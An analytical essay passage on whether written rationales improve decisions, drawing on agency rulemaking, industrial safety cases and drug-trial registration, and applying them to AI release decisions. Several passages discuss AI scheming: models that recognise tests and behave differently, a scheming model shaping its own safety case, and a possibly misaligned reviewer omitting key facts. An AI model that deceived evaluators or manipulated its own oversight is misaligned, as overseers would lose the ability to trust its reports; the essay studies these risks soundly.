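Agencies write at this length to satisfy judges, and Moffa (2020), in *Word Limited*, tested whether the extra pages help rules survive in court. He collected 131 EPA rules, issued between 1973 and 2017, that a federal appeals court or the Supreme Court had reviewed. About 55% survived. Rules that judges struck down or sent back averaged 63.5 pages, and those they upheld averaged 52. When Moffa left out seven outliers, shorter rules survived significantly more often, but length still explained less than 5% of the variation in results.

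Part of that pattern comes from 31 short rules in which the EPA approved or rejected a state's plan for cleaner air. They averaged 24 pages, and courts upheld 68% of them, against 51% of the rest. Agencies also presumably write the longest explanations for the rules they expect to have trouble defending. And Moffa's sample would leave out any rule whose long preamble discouraged a lawsuit altogether. So his results cannot show that a particular rule would have done as well in court with half the explanation. But they do suggest that agencies have little evidence for believing that longer explanations protect their rules in court.

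In 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission lost a case over a rule requiring companies to disclose more about buying back their own shares. Its staff had held 20 meetings and evaluated 183 comments, and the final rule included 179 pages of justification and replies. An appeals court still held that the SEC had failed to respond to comments and had not properly analyzed costs and benefits.

Phillips and Moffa think the SEC's staff had almost certainly considered those points and could have proved it with internal documents. They would let an agency answer a challenge with memos and emails from the time of the decision. Courts could then accept shorter preambles and still reject reasons invented for the lawsuit. The proposal is attractive because staff who email each other about a problem are usually trying to solve it. Phillips and Moffa describe preambles, by contrast, as documents that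 agencies prepare for litigation, and they doubt that agency heads read every word of them.

But under their proposal the agency would choose which documents to produce. The revealing papers in the census case were the ones the Department of Commerce had not planned to file. An agency would show the court records of the meeting where staff discussed an objection, and might leave out the email in which the director said the decision was final anyway.

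Moffa did find one advantage in longer rules. The more words a rule contained, the larger the net benefits (benefits minus costs) the EPA estimated for it. He regards this as a sign that longer rules are worth the effort. However, the estimates are the EPA's own, and an agency will naturally write more about a rule that affects the whole country than about one that affects a few factories. The correlation does not show that the writing added any of the benefit.

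### Do agencies take longer, or give up?

Lawyers use the term "ossification" for the way requirements such as the duty to give reasons slow rulemaking. In the classic account, published in 1992, the law professor Thomas McGarity argued that rulemaking had become rigid and burdensome since the mid-1970s because Congress, the White House and above all the courts kept adding requirements. An agency by then needed a "Herculean effort", he wrote, to assemble the evidence and write a preamble that would satisfy a judge. McGarity expected agencies to respond by taking longer, abandoning proposals, or avoiding rules altogether.

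Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst had already described something like this in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), a study of the traffic safety agency that lost the State Farm case over airbags. Yackee and Yackee (2012) report in *Testing the Ossification Thesis* that the agency lost six of twelve court cases about its rules but only one about a recall of defective cars. It largely stopped writing safety standards in advance and turned to recalls.

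A standard can prevent deaths, while a recall starts only after faulty cars are on the road. If Mashaw and Harfst are right, the duty to explain pushed the agency towards decisions that were easier to defend and probably worse for drivers. An AI lab might similarly choose "limited previews" if it had to justify every public launch but not the previews.

Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee doubted that such cases were typical. They collected every rule that the Department of the Interior proposed for public comment between 1950 and 1990, on subjects including hunting, mining and endangered species. The collection included 2,718 final rules. Because McGarity and others dated the start of ossification to the mid-1970s, the Yackees compared rules proposed up to 1975 with rules proposed later.

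| Interior Department proposals | 1950–1975 | 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Share that became final rules | Nearly 89% | Nearly 88% |
| Of those, share final within about 200 days | About 80% | About 40% |
| Share final within a year | About 90% | About 65% |
| Time until 90% were final | About one year | About two years |

The department issued over 50% more rules a year in the later period, and almost the same share of its proposals survived. Yackee and Yackee conclude that the evidence for ossification as a serious or widespread problem is mixed and relatively weak. Their earlier article, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), covers all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and also largely rejects the ossification thesis. It reports signs that procedural requirements speed rules up, though the effect may fade or reverse for proposals that have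 been waiting a long time.

Even so, the department became noticeably slower, finishing half as many of its successful proposals within 200 days as before. A better rule may justify that delay. The rising number of rules is also weak evidence that the requirements were harmless, because Congress was giving the department more to do. The Fish and Wildlife Service, for example, increased its output by more than 170%, largely because of the Endangered Species Act of 1973. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly argues that the growth of federal regulation does not show how fast it would have grown under other procedures.

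Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, objects that the Interior study measured the wrong thing. He accepts that agencies can issue routine rules quickly, and most rules are routine, but he thinks the problem affects the roughly one hundred rules a year with large economic consequences. He also points out that the study counted time only from the publication of a proposal, when most of the work was already done. Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters examined 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution and found that the agency took about four years to reach a proposal and another year and a half to finish the rule.

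The Interior Department figures partly support Pierce. Between 1974 and 1990, the Fish and Wildlife Service finished virtually all its ordinary rules within a year of proposing them, but it finished slightly less than 60% of its Endangered Species Act rules in that time. Those rules involve disputed science and angry landowners. But Pierce admits that nobody has systematically measured the total time and effort behind a large sample of major rules. The evidence for his side comes mostly from studies of one or a few rules each.

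It is also hard to tell how much of any delay comes from writing reasons, because White House review expanded during the same years and major rules are difficult anyway. Moffa reports that in Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong's 1992 study of 150 EPA rules from the late 1980s, the length of the published rule did not predict how long the EPA took to finish it. Only the attention of senior officials mattered in all three of the study's statistical models.

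In 1852, when steamboat boilers often exploded, Congress created a board of inspectors to make safety rules. The board had to state reasons for its actions, but federal courts could not review those actions. Pierce, relying on Mashaw's research, reports that within five years the board had done everything it needed to do to make explosions less common. He uses the example to criticise judicial review, but it also helps separate the effect of writing reasons from the effect of defending them in court. It is weak evidence on its own, because it involves one board with a fairly well-defined engineering problem. Still, it suggests that agencies slow down mainly because they expect hostile lawyers to search their explanations for gaps, and much less because they have to write them.

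Courts do not review an AI lab's reasons for a release the way they review an agency's reasons for a rule. Labs therefore have less incentive to spend years preparing a defence, but also less to look for gaps in their reasoning.

### What agencies do after a remand

A remand gives the best chance of seeing whether better reasons lead to different decisions, because the agency has to reconsider a choice it has already made. It can change the decision, or keep it and write a better explanation. In *To the Chevron Station*, Schuck and Elliott (1990) noted that administrative lawyers constantly propose reforms to judicial review on the assumption that a court's ruling changes what an agency does next, and they set out to test that assumption.

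Agencies made major changes after about 40% of remands, according to a post on Notice & Comment, a higher rate than its writer expected. Remands therefore do more than make agencies rewrite their explanations. Agencies changed only the explanation in at most 60% of cases, because some of the remaining cases will have involved smaller changes to the decision itself.

The 40% figure is dated, since it comes from cases in the 1980s and the post reports finding no recent equivalent in a brief search. Schuck and Elliott's wider sample of appeals court decisions, which Moffa describes, contained 1,082 rulings on individual cases and only 57 on rules. If the remands had a similar mix, the 40% mostly describes decisions about a single company or person. An agency can reverse those fairly easily, but changing a national rule can mean starting a new round of public comment.

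A changed decision is not always a better one. An agency may change course because it saw that its argument was wrong, but it may also do so because a new president appointed a new head or because the fight was no longer worth the money. The government ran out of time in both the DACA and census cases, so those outcomes are not evidence of whether its policies were wise.

According to a review on Jotwell, a website where law professors recommend scholarship, William Jordan studied 71 cases in which courts had sent rules back to agencies and concluded that judicial review "did not significantly impede agencies in the pursuit of their policy goals". This is reassuring about ossification, but it also means that agencies usually got roughly what they had originally wanted, which is less encouraging for anyone who hopes that giving reasons changes minds.

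Jordan's conclusion and the 40% figure could both be right. An agency might rewrite half of a pollution rule after a remand, dropping the parts it could not defend, and still cut pollution by about as much as it had planned. In that case the duty to explain would have improved the rule's details without changing its purpose. An AI lab that reconsidered a release might likewise add a safeguard or delay access for some customers without cancelling the launch.

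### Analysis written to support a choice

Since 1981, presidents have required agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of major rules before issuing them, and a White House office reviews the results. This analysis is closer to what AI labs do than a preamble is, because it is supposed to help the agency choose. But an official who already favours a rule can have the analysis written to support it, by picking generous assumptions or comparing the rule only with doing nothing.

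In *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?* (2008), Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock reviewed the evidence and found little sign that requiring economic analysis had much general effect. Many of the analyses fell short of basic standards for economic research. The requirement might still pay for itself if it occasionally prevented a bad rule, because a major rule can cost billions of dollars and an analysis costs far less. That defence is reasonable, but it would justify almost any paperwork for a large enough decision.

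Stuart Shapiro and John Morrall tried a more direct test in *The Triumph of Regulatory Politics* (2012), using more than a hundred major rules from the 2000s. If analysis guided the choices, rules with fuller analysis should have had larger net benefits, but they found no such relationship. Net benefits were larger for rules that drew few comments and for rules issued before the last months of a presidency. Perhaps analysis can influence only decisions that nobody powerful cares much about. Shapiro and Morrall had to use the agencies' own estimates of net benefits, so their comparison could not identify rules whose analysis was thorough because someone had worked hard to make the rule look good.

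Shapiro and Morrall's finding seems to conflict with Moffa's result that longer EPA rules had larger net benefits. But Moffa counted the words in each rule, and word counts tend to increase with the size of the problem. Shapiro and Morrall looked at how much information the analysis provided. An agency can publish a very long rule without carefully comparing the alternatives.

Wagner, one of the researchers who timed the EPA's rules, identified a different problem in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (1995). Wagner argued that agencies often present policy choices as scientific findings. For example, if rats get cancer after large doses of a chemical, the EPA has to estimate what tiny doses do to people over a lifetime before it can set a safe limit. Several mathematical models may fit the rat data equally well but give very different answers, and choosing the most cautious one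 is a policy decision about how much risk people should bear. Agencies have reason to present that decision as science, because judges are reluctant to overrule scientists and a politician can avoid blame for an expensive limit by saying that the science required it.

In a science charade, an agency's rationale is detailed, technical and honest about the data but omits the real reason for the choice. Pressure to give reasons may encourage this, since a choice is easier to defend as a modelling result than as a decision to be careful. A lab deciding whether an AI model has crossed a capability threshold faces the same temptation. If the lab's document goes directly from test scores to a conclusion, the document probably omits a judgment about how much uncertainty the company was willing to accept.

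Environmental impact statements are the closest government equivalent of a mandated written rationale. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, a federal agency planning a project such as a highway or dam must first describe its likely environmental effects and the alternatives. The Act does not require the agency to choose the least harmful option. The Supreme Court said in 1989 that the Act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". So if impact statements improve decisions, they must do so by informing officials or embarrassing them.

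The White House's Council on Environmental Quality found that environmental impact statements finished between 2010 and 2018 took an average of about four and a half years, and that the average final statement was more than 600 pages long. In 2023 Congress limited most of these statements to 150 pages, not counting appendices.

In *Forecasts and Environmental Decisionmaking* (1987), Paul Culhane, Paul Friesema and Janice Beecher compared the forecasts in a sample of environmental impact statements with what happened after the projects went ahead. Few of the forecasts were clearly wrong, but many were so vague that almost any outcome would have fitted them. For example, officials who write that a road "may affect" a wetland have technically disclosed the risk but can't later be proved wrong.

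Serge Taylor was more hopeful in *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a study of the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers. The law made these agencies hire environmental specialists, who then tried to persuade their colleagues. They had the most influence when outside campaigners could sue the agency, because specialists could then warn managers that a project would not survive a lawsuit. On this account, the statement was useful largely because preparing it brought different people into the discussion, and those people needed outside support.

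### Changes before anyone outside sees a draft

Defenders of the duty to give reasons can reply that much of this evidence misses what happens before publication. Officials who know that a judge may read their explanation may drop a weak argument, or a weak rule, before it is published. The New York police stops changed on the day officers learned that supervisors would read their notes, and officials may react the same way to the prospect of a court case.

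How agencies work gives some support for this. Pierce quotes Wagner, Barnes and Peters, who found that a rule must be "essentially in final form at the proposed rule stage" to survive in court. If so, any improvement would come mostly during the four years before the proposal, where Yackee and Yackee could not observe it. Any influence courts have also comes mainly from what officials expect judges to do. Coglianese (2002), in *Empirical Analysis and Administrative Law*, reported that challengers sued over about 26% of EPA rules, and that only about 29% of the suits ended in a decision by appeals judges. If each of those rules attracted one suit, judges would have ruled on about one EPA rule in thirteen.

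Expecting a court case can also make decisions worse. Pierce suggests that an agency will seldom attempt a major rule if it expects years of work and only an even chance of winning. If an agency drops a life-saving rule because it is too hard to defend, it leaves no more evidence than when it sensibly drops a bad one. Yackee and Yackee acknowledge that they could not test whether agencies were quietly giving up on controversial proposals.

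Agencies' win rates in court don't reveal much about whether the duty to give reasons has improved their decisions. *Deference Realities* (2026), which uses language models to analyse about 500,000 published federal appeals decisions, describes many factors that can distort conclusions drawn from these rates. For example, if courts became stricter and agencies responded by writing better rules, agencies might win just as often as before.

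Researchers have sometimes found that officials did not adapt as legal scholars expected. Courts used to accept an agency's reading of its own unclear regulations, a practice called Auer deference. Critics predicted that agencies would write deliberately vague rules and decide later what they meant. *The Self-Delegation False Alarm* examines the text of federal rules from 1982 to 2016 and finds no measurable increase in vagueness. By one measure, rules arguably became more specific. So the claim that officials improve their drafts because they expect judges to read them also needs evidence.

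Researchers could compare similar rules from just before and just after a ruling that changed what agencies expected from courts, and look for differences in how many alternatives the agencies discussed or how openly they admitted uncertainty. The Supreme Court's 2024 decision to stop deferring to agencies' readings of statutes is one such ruling. If officials write with judges in mind, the legal parts of preambles should have changed more than the scientific parts. Law professor Daniel Deacon has drafted a report on how agencies should write preambles after recent rulings, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Forthcoming ACUS Paper Explores Whether Agency Experts Are “Unbothered” By Loper Bright* (2026). He drafted it for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure.

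Published text would still leave out the rules that agencies abandoned. To study those, researchers would need internal records such as the EPA's rule-tracking system, which Kerwin and Furlong used. If that system also lists projects that never reached a proposal, researchers could count how many the agency dropped and check at what stage and whether the staff gave legal risk as the reason.

Researchers could also compare successive drafts of the same rule. Some of the necessary records already exist, because a 1993 presidential order requires agencies to identify the changes they make to a major rule during White House review. But those records begin after the agency has finished its own draft, and the most useful version would be the earliest one, from before the lawyers became involved. To test whether the changes were improvements, researchers could give independent specialists the first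 and last drafts without saying which was which, and ask them to judge the decision in each, ignoring the quality of the writing. An AI lab could run the same test on its own releases if it saved the launch plan on the day someone began writing the rationale.

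## What have safety cases shown about written arguments for going ahead?

Companies in several dangerous industries have to make a convincing case before they can go ahead, whereas an American agency explains a rule so that a judge can check it afterwards. A British nuclear operator, for example, may not start up its plant until a regulator agrees with its safety case, a written argument that the plant is safe. AI labs have borrowed the idea for decisions about releasing models.

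### A safety case for a hospital pump

Suppose a hospital wants to buy electronic pumps that feed morphine into a patient's vein. The manufacturer might argue like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The pump will not give a patient a fatal dose of morphine. |
| Argument | A patient can get too much only if someone types in too high a rate or the motor runs too fast. The software rejects any rate above a fixed limit, and a separate sensor stops a runaway motor. |
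| Evidence | In 5,000 trial entries, the software rejected every rate above the limit. In 300 trials with a faulty motor, the sensor stopped it every time. |
| Defeater | The fixed limit is safe for an adult but could kill a small child. |

A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. In this case the evidence still holds, since the software did reject every rate above the limit. But the trials tested a limit set for adults, and the claim covers everyone. The manufacturer could add a lower limit for children, or the hospital could keep the pumps off the children's ward and narrow the claim to match.

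A nurse reading the case might think of another defeater. Someone could load a syringe with morphine ten times stronger than usual, and the pump would then deliver a fatal dose at a permitted rate. The argument listed two routes to an overdose, but there are at least three, and more trials of the listed two would never reveal this one.

### Where regulators require safety cases

The British practice grew out of the licensing rules that followed a fire at the Windscale nuclear reactor in 1957. It spread to offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that every operator submit a safety case. Since the 1990s, the regulator has had to accept a safety case before anyone can run an offshore installation in British waters. Britain's Ministry of Defence also requires safety cases for military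 equipment, including aircraft.

The alternative to a safety case is a list of rules, such as how thick a pipe must be. Compliance with rules is easier to check, but rules suit familiar designs better than new ones. A safety case requires the company, which knows its own plant best, to work out what could go wrong. The argument for wanting safety cases from AI labs is much the same, because nobody yet knows enough about frontier models to write a good list of rules.

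### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, an old patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. In his 2009 review for the government, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that escaped fuel had most likely reached a very hot air duct inside the aircraft. The danger came from design changes going back decades.

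The Nimrod's safety case should have found this. BAE Systems, the company responsible for the design, did most of the analysis between 2001 and 2004 for a project team at the Ministry of Defence. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. When BAE Systems presented the work as finished, it had left about 40% of the hazards unresolved and about 30% "unclassified", and it did not tell its customer how many. The project team accepted the work, and QinetiQ approved it without reading BAE's reports.

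Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to complete. He believed a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the crash.

Everyone involved treated the conclusion as settled before the analysis began, so the document was a post hoc justification. Most troubling, BAE's own analysis left many questions about hazards unanswered. These should have stopped anyone from signing, but they made no difference because nobody with the power to withhold approval was looking for a reason to do so.

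Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but call them "risk cases". He wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written by people who know the equipment, instead of bought from consultants. He also complained that many cases in other fields were self-fulfilling, because the people writing them set out to show that a system was safe.

One disaster is not enough to tell how often this happens. Inquiries follow accidents, so the public learns a lot about safety cases that failed and almost nothing about those that worked, such as one whose authors found a fire hazard and moved the duct.

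### Arguing for safety or looking for danger

In 2011, Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, turned Haddon-Cave's complaint about self-fulfilling safety cases into a general argument. People who set out to support a conclusion tend to notice evidence that fits it and explain away the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Engineers writing a safety case start with the conclusion that the system is safe and then have to support it. Leveson thought they should instead try to show how the system could be unsafe.

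An engineer who has to prove a hospital pump safe will probably run another thousand trials of the rate limit, while one who has to find ways the pump could kill a patient will soon think of someone using the wrong syringe. Both may be equally honest and skilled, but the second task leads more naturally to the overlooked danger.

Defenders of safety cases usually accept that the bias is real and offer ways to counter it, such as independent challenge. British nuclear sites need a safety committee that includes outsiders, and the regulator can refuse permission. The Nimrod team also had an independent adviser, but this did not help because the adviser did not read the work and had little reason to object. To work, challenge seems to need someone who reads the evidence and can stop the project without losing their fee.

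Another remedy is to put the defeaters in the case itself. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University proposed that confidence in a claim should grow only as engineers eliminate reasons to doubt it. Once the wrong syringe is on the list, 5,000 successful trials of the rate limit add little confidence because they don't remove that doubt. Listing defeaters lets reviewers see a gap, but the people writing the case still choose which ones to include, and they can list one, call it minor and carry on.

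A company could also give someone the duty to argue against a release. This comes closest to what Leveson wanted, but the person needs to believe the argument. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that groups produced more and better solutions when one member really disagreed than when one member played devil's advocate. A safety team that already doubts a release might therefore write a better opposing case than a colleague assigned the job by rota.

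Anthropic tried a version of this in 2025, when it published an early report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. Its internal Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, saw evidence that wasn't in the report and wrote their own public reviews. Both agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the level of risk but doubted some of its arguments and evidence.

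### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

Nobody has good evidence that safety cases improve decisions. John Knight and colleagues reviewed the question for NASA in 2017 and found mostly the opinions and experience of people who use safety cases, and very little measurement of results.

It would be difficult to test safety cases fairly. Disasters are rare, so a country might need decades of records to detect a change. Regulators that require safety cases usually require them from every operator, which leaves no comparison group. Britain has not had another offshore disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since it introduced safety cases, but at about the same time it also required emergency shut-off valves on pipelines and moved offshore safety to a different regulator. Norway, which drills in the same sea, does not require operators to have a formal safety case accepted by a regulator, and it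 has also avoided a disaster on that scale in that time.

Researchers could measure more immediate effects, such as how many hazards engineers find and fix while preparing a case. Engineers could secretly plant faults in a system, and researchers could then ask one team to write a safety case for it and another to do an ordinary hazard analysis. That would test Leveson's argument directly, without waiting for an accident. Until someone runs this experiment at a reasonable scale, the best argument for safety cases is that writing one gives engineers an opportunity to look for hazards, and the strongest objection is that some will promote the system instead.

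### Safety cases for AI releases

Recent proposals would have labs base release decisions on a safety case. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four arguments a lab could make: that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that the lab's controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. As models become more capable, labs have to move from the first argument towards the others, which are harder to support.

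In 2025, Google DeepMind published an argument that Gemini 2.5 lacked the stealth and the awareness of its own situation that it would need to cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly working against its developers.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tested whether a customer could use that case. They invented RobotCorp, a company whose robots work alongside people in factories and laboratories and which wanted a Gemini coding agent to write its software. The case did not transfer because Google DeepMind had made its claim about deployment inside Google, where it could assume that Google's staff and systems were monitoring the model, and a customer does not get that monitoring with the model. The case also covered only very large harms, which Barrett and colleagues took to mean more than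 $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses under $10 million.

They eventually listed 18 defeaters for RobotCorp's own case. For example, a model might recognise a test and behave differently, or an AI might act faster than human overseers could respond. Another was that no calculation supported RobotCorp's risk target of one in 10,000. Many of the defeaters remained unresolved.

The list changed the decision. The team could not find a convincing argument for using the agent across the company, so it restricted the agent to writing product code and added controls. It then gave up on approving deployment and asked only whether RobotCorp should pay to develop the controls and gather more evidence. Supporters of written reasons hope for this kind of change, but it happened in a role-play where nobody would lose money by waiting.

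Barrett and colleagues recommend that labs publish safety cases that customers can build on, stating the conditions under which each claim holds. Makers of safety-critical parts for trains and cars already do this. For the pump, the condition might be "adult wards only". For an AI model, it might be that a person reviews all the code the model writes. A customer who skipped the review would then know that the lab's argument no longer applied.

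### Does the person who signs understand the argument?

A good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, because it was hard to write one without that understanding. Barrett and colleagues warn that this evidence is no longer reliable. Companies are under pressure to decide quickly, which leaves less time for scrutiny, and AI can produce a document that reads coherently even if no person has understood the subject. A chief executive could approve a well-organised 200-page case that a model drafted overnight, even though neither the executive nor the staff who commissioned it may know which claim matters most.

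The AI system under assessment might help to write its own safety case. This resembles the problem of AI-written design records that contained details nobody had mentioned in the meeting, but the stakes are higher. Barrett and colleagues treat the system's involvement as a danger in itself, since a scheming model could shape the argument or make it so complicated that reviewers gave up and accepted it.

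Under one proposal, two documents would accompany a safety case. One of them, the Understanding Basis, explains why the available knowledge is good enough for the particular decision. Among other things, its writers must list the simplifications they rely on, say whether each is close enough to the truth, and compare the argument with what people in other fields know. When the RobotCorp team read official guidance on employees who betray their employers, they realised they had not considered an AI system that influences staff or helps a malicious employee.

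The decision-maker writes the other document, a Personal Understanding Statement, and shows that they can do five things with the case. For a hospital director deciding whether to buy the pumps, the tests might look like this:

| Ability | What the director might have to do |
|---|---|
| Reason | Trace how the trials support the claim about fatal doses |
| Explain | Describe the argument in plain words to a sceptical nurse |
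| Predict | Say what would happen to the argument if a children's ward used the pumps |
| Challenge | Think of a way the argument could fail, such as the wrong syringe |
| Revise | Say what the claim should be if the sensor turns out to be unreliable |

Barrett and colleagues add deliberately difficult tests. The decision-maker might have to defend the case without help from AI, or find the flaw in a plausible AI-generated argument. Either test would be hard to pass after reading only a summary.

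Nobody running a large company can understand every test, so decision-makers may rely on other people's understanding if they say where they do so and why it is justified. They also keep a register of what they don't understand and note whether the decision depends on each item. For example, a director may rely on trials of the pump's sensor without knowing how it works, but one who doesn't know whether the rate limit suits children must find out or keep the pumps off the children's ward.

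The proposal is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. Four people applied it to a fictional company over 12 weeks, with support from a team leader and Robin Bloomfield, who had devised the method. They wrote the tests of understanding but never gave them to anyone. Even so, drafting the statements led the participants to admit gaps in their understanding of a case they had built themselves.

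The method's checks on bias also depend on who uses them. One check is for "pathological coherence", which means a case is consistent because its authors left out awkward facts. The team wrote "None identified" under that heading, but under another they admitted that their case still contained Google DeepMind's argument, which they had described elsewhere as flawed.

Reliance on others could weaken the tests further. Barrett and colleagues point out that a chief executive may defer to a chief technology officer, who defers to a head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. The statement may then certify little more than each person's trust in the one below. An executive could also understand the risk well enough to pass all five tests and still release a model because a competitor was about to launch. But the tests would make it harder for that executive to say afterwards that nobody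 had explained the risk.

### Claude's review of Anthropic's risk assessment

Anthropic has also had its own model check a safety argument, the misalignment section of its August 2026 Risk Report. The report includes the model's review, which is about two pages long. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or redacted too much of what the company knew. The model finished the review in 24 minutes.

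Claude began by stating its conflict of interest, as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It called the section candid and largely faithful, and then made three criticisms:

- One part was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism for excluding data, on which the argument relied, had failed repeatedly, and some of the tests had leaked into the training data. A model that has already seen a test may pass it without having the quality that the test is supposed to measure.
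- Anthropic had redacted the whole account of an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the model's alignment. Claude thought a less specific version could have appeared.

The review also disclosed that senior people had disagreed over whether to raise the risk rating from very low to low. Rationales seldom record such disagreements, which would help readers judge how close a decision was. Anthropic published the report even though it called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time.

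Claude checked whether the document matches the company's own records, which an outside reader usually cannot do. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied only on the internal version of the report. A reviewer that can search the company's messages has a large advantage in finding omissions. QinetiQ could have learned about the Nimrod's open hazards by reading the reports, and an AI reviewer would at least have read them.

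The review is much weaker evidence on the section's main question, whether Claude models are secretly misaligned. If they were, the reviewer might be misaligned too, and might leave out whatever mattered most. Using another company's model would reduce this problem, but Anthropic would have to let a competitor's product read its internal messages. Claude also had access only to what people had written down, so if Anthropic's leaders had settled the rating in a conversation, Claude would have found no record of it.

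The response to the criticisms matters as much as their quality. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, Zvi (2026) complains that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points but leaves its conclusions unchanged. Barrett and colleagues list this fault as a warning sign, asking whether doubts are "acknowledged only locally but neutralised globally". Anthropic could reply that it raised the overall rating to allow for uncertainty, even though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". But it said nothing comparable about Claude's criticisms, which it described as fair without saying how serious a criticism would have to be to delay publication or change the rating.

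## Does fixing the criteria in advance keep the reasons honest?

Before testing a model, a lab can write down which results would delay its release. This limits what the lab can argue later. It should also make a favourable rationale more informative, and simple arithmetic shows by how much.

### How much should a favourable rationale change a reader's mind?

Suppose an outsider is 90% confident that a lab's next release will be acceptably safe, and the lab then publishes a rationale concluding that it is. How much her confidence should rise depends on how often the lab would reach the same conclusion about an unsafe release.

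At the first lab, staff write towards a conclusion that the leaders have already reached. They produce a favourable rationale for 99% of acceptable releases and 95% of unacceptable ones. Out of 1,000 releases, 900 are acceptable, and 891 of those get a favourable rationale, as do 95 of the 100 unacceptable ones. So 891 of the 986 favourable rationales, or 90.4%, describe acceptable releases. Since 90% of all releases are acceptable, an outsider who reads one of these long documents learns almost nothing about the model.

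Suppose a second lab fixes its criteria in advance and has someone review the result, and that this cuts the share of unacceptable releases that get favourable rationales from 95% to 30%. Favourable rationales then go to 891 acceptable releases and 30 unacceptable ones, so reading one raises her confidence that the release is acceptable from 90% to 96.7%.

| | Conclusion reached beforehand | Fixed criteria and review |
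|---|---|---|
| Favourable rationale when the release is acceptable | 99% | 99% |
| Favourable rationale when it is not | 95% | 30% |
| Reader's confidence after a favourable rationale | 90.4% | 96.7% |
| Reader's confidence after an unfavourable rationale | 64.3% | 11.4% |

At the first lab, only 14 releases in 1,000 get an unfavourable rationale, and nine of those are acceptable. Reading one would lower the reader's confidence that the release is acceptable to 64%, a much bigger change than a favourable rationale produces, but she would rarely see one. At the second lab, 79 releases get an unfavourable rationale and 70 of them are unacceptable, so if the reader sees one, she should conclude that the model is probably unsafe.

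The calculation depends only on her starting confidence and the ratio between the two rates, which is 99 to 95 at the first lab and 99 to 30 at the second. A longer rationale or one covering more tests helps her only if the extra work makes the lab less likely to approve an unsafe model or more likely to approve a safe one.

Outsiders don't know these rates for any real lab. They see mostly favourable rationales, because a lab has little reason to publish a full assessment of a model it never releases. Medical researchers have had a similar problem with drug trials, and they can compare results from before and after they had to set their criteria in advance.

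### Heart trials before and after registration

A trial of a heart drug might measure heart attacks, strokes, blood pressure, deaths and several other things. If the researchers can choose the main measure after seeing the data, they have a good chance of finding one that seems to have improved. With a standard statistical test, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to help on any one measure, and about a 22% chance of appearing to help on at least one of ten unrelated measures. Real measures overlap, which lowers the second figure, but being able to choose afterward still makes a positive result much less informative.

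A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where researchers declare a trial's main outcome before they publish. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements for heart and blood vessel disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication but none of the earlier ones.

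Of the 25 registered trials, 12 found a significant benefit on a measure of heart disease other than their main outcome. If their researchers had been free to choose the main outcome at the end, almost half of the trials might have reported a success. Kaplan and Irvin point out that the results might then have looked much like those from before 2000.

The analysis ruled out some other explanations. Researchers compared the treatment with a placebo in 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones, so the later drugs did not face noticeably tougher comparisons. Journals' preference for positive results is not the explanation either, because nearly all trials of this size get published.

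Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the decline, and other explanations are possible. Routine care for heart patients kept improving, which left a new treatment less room to help. The institute also became directly involved in running nearly 80% of the later trials. No unregistered trials appeared after 2000, so nobody can compare registered and unregistered trials from the same years.

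The dates in their own list weaken the case a little more. Of the 25 later trials, 18 were first funded before 2000, so researchers probably registered them well after designing them. Registration could still have stopped the researchers from switching outcomes at the end, but it can't have influenced which treatments they chose to test.

The share of trials with no significant result can also rise long after registration becomes normal. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* covers 35 fertility trials in four leading medical journals. The share with no significant result on the main outcome rose from 60% in 2010–2015 to 75% in 2021–2025, while the share with at least 700 participants rose from 20% to 83%. The first period contains only five trials, so the trend may mean little, but it shows how easily a before-and-after comparison can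 confuse the effects of two changes that happen together.

### Deciding to publish before seeing the results

Some psychology journals go further than registration by offering registered reports. Reviewers assess the question and the method, and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. The journal can't then reject the paper for lacking a positive result, so researchers don't need one to get published.

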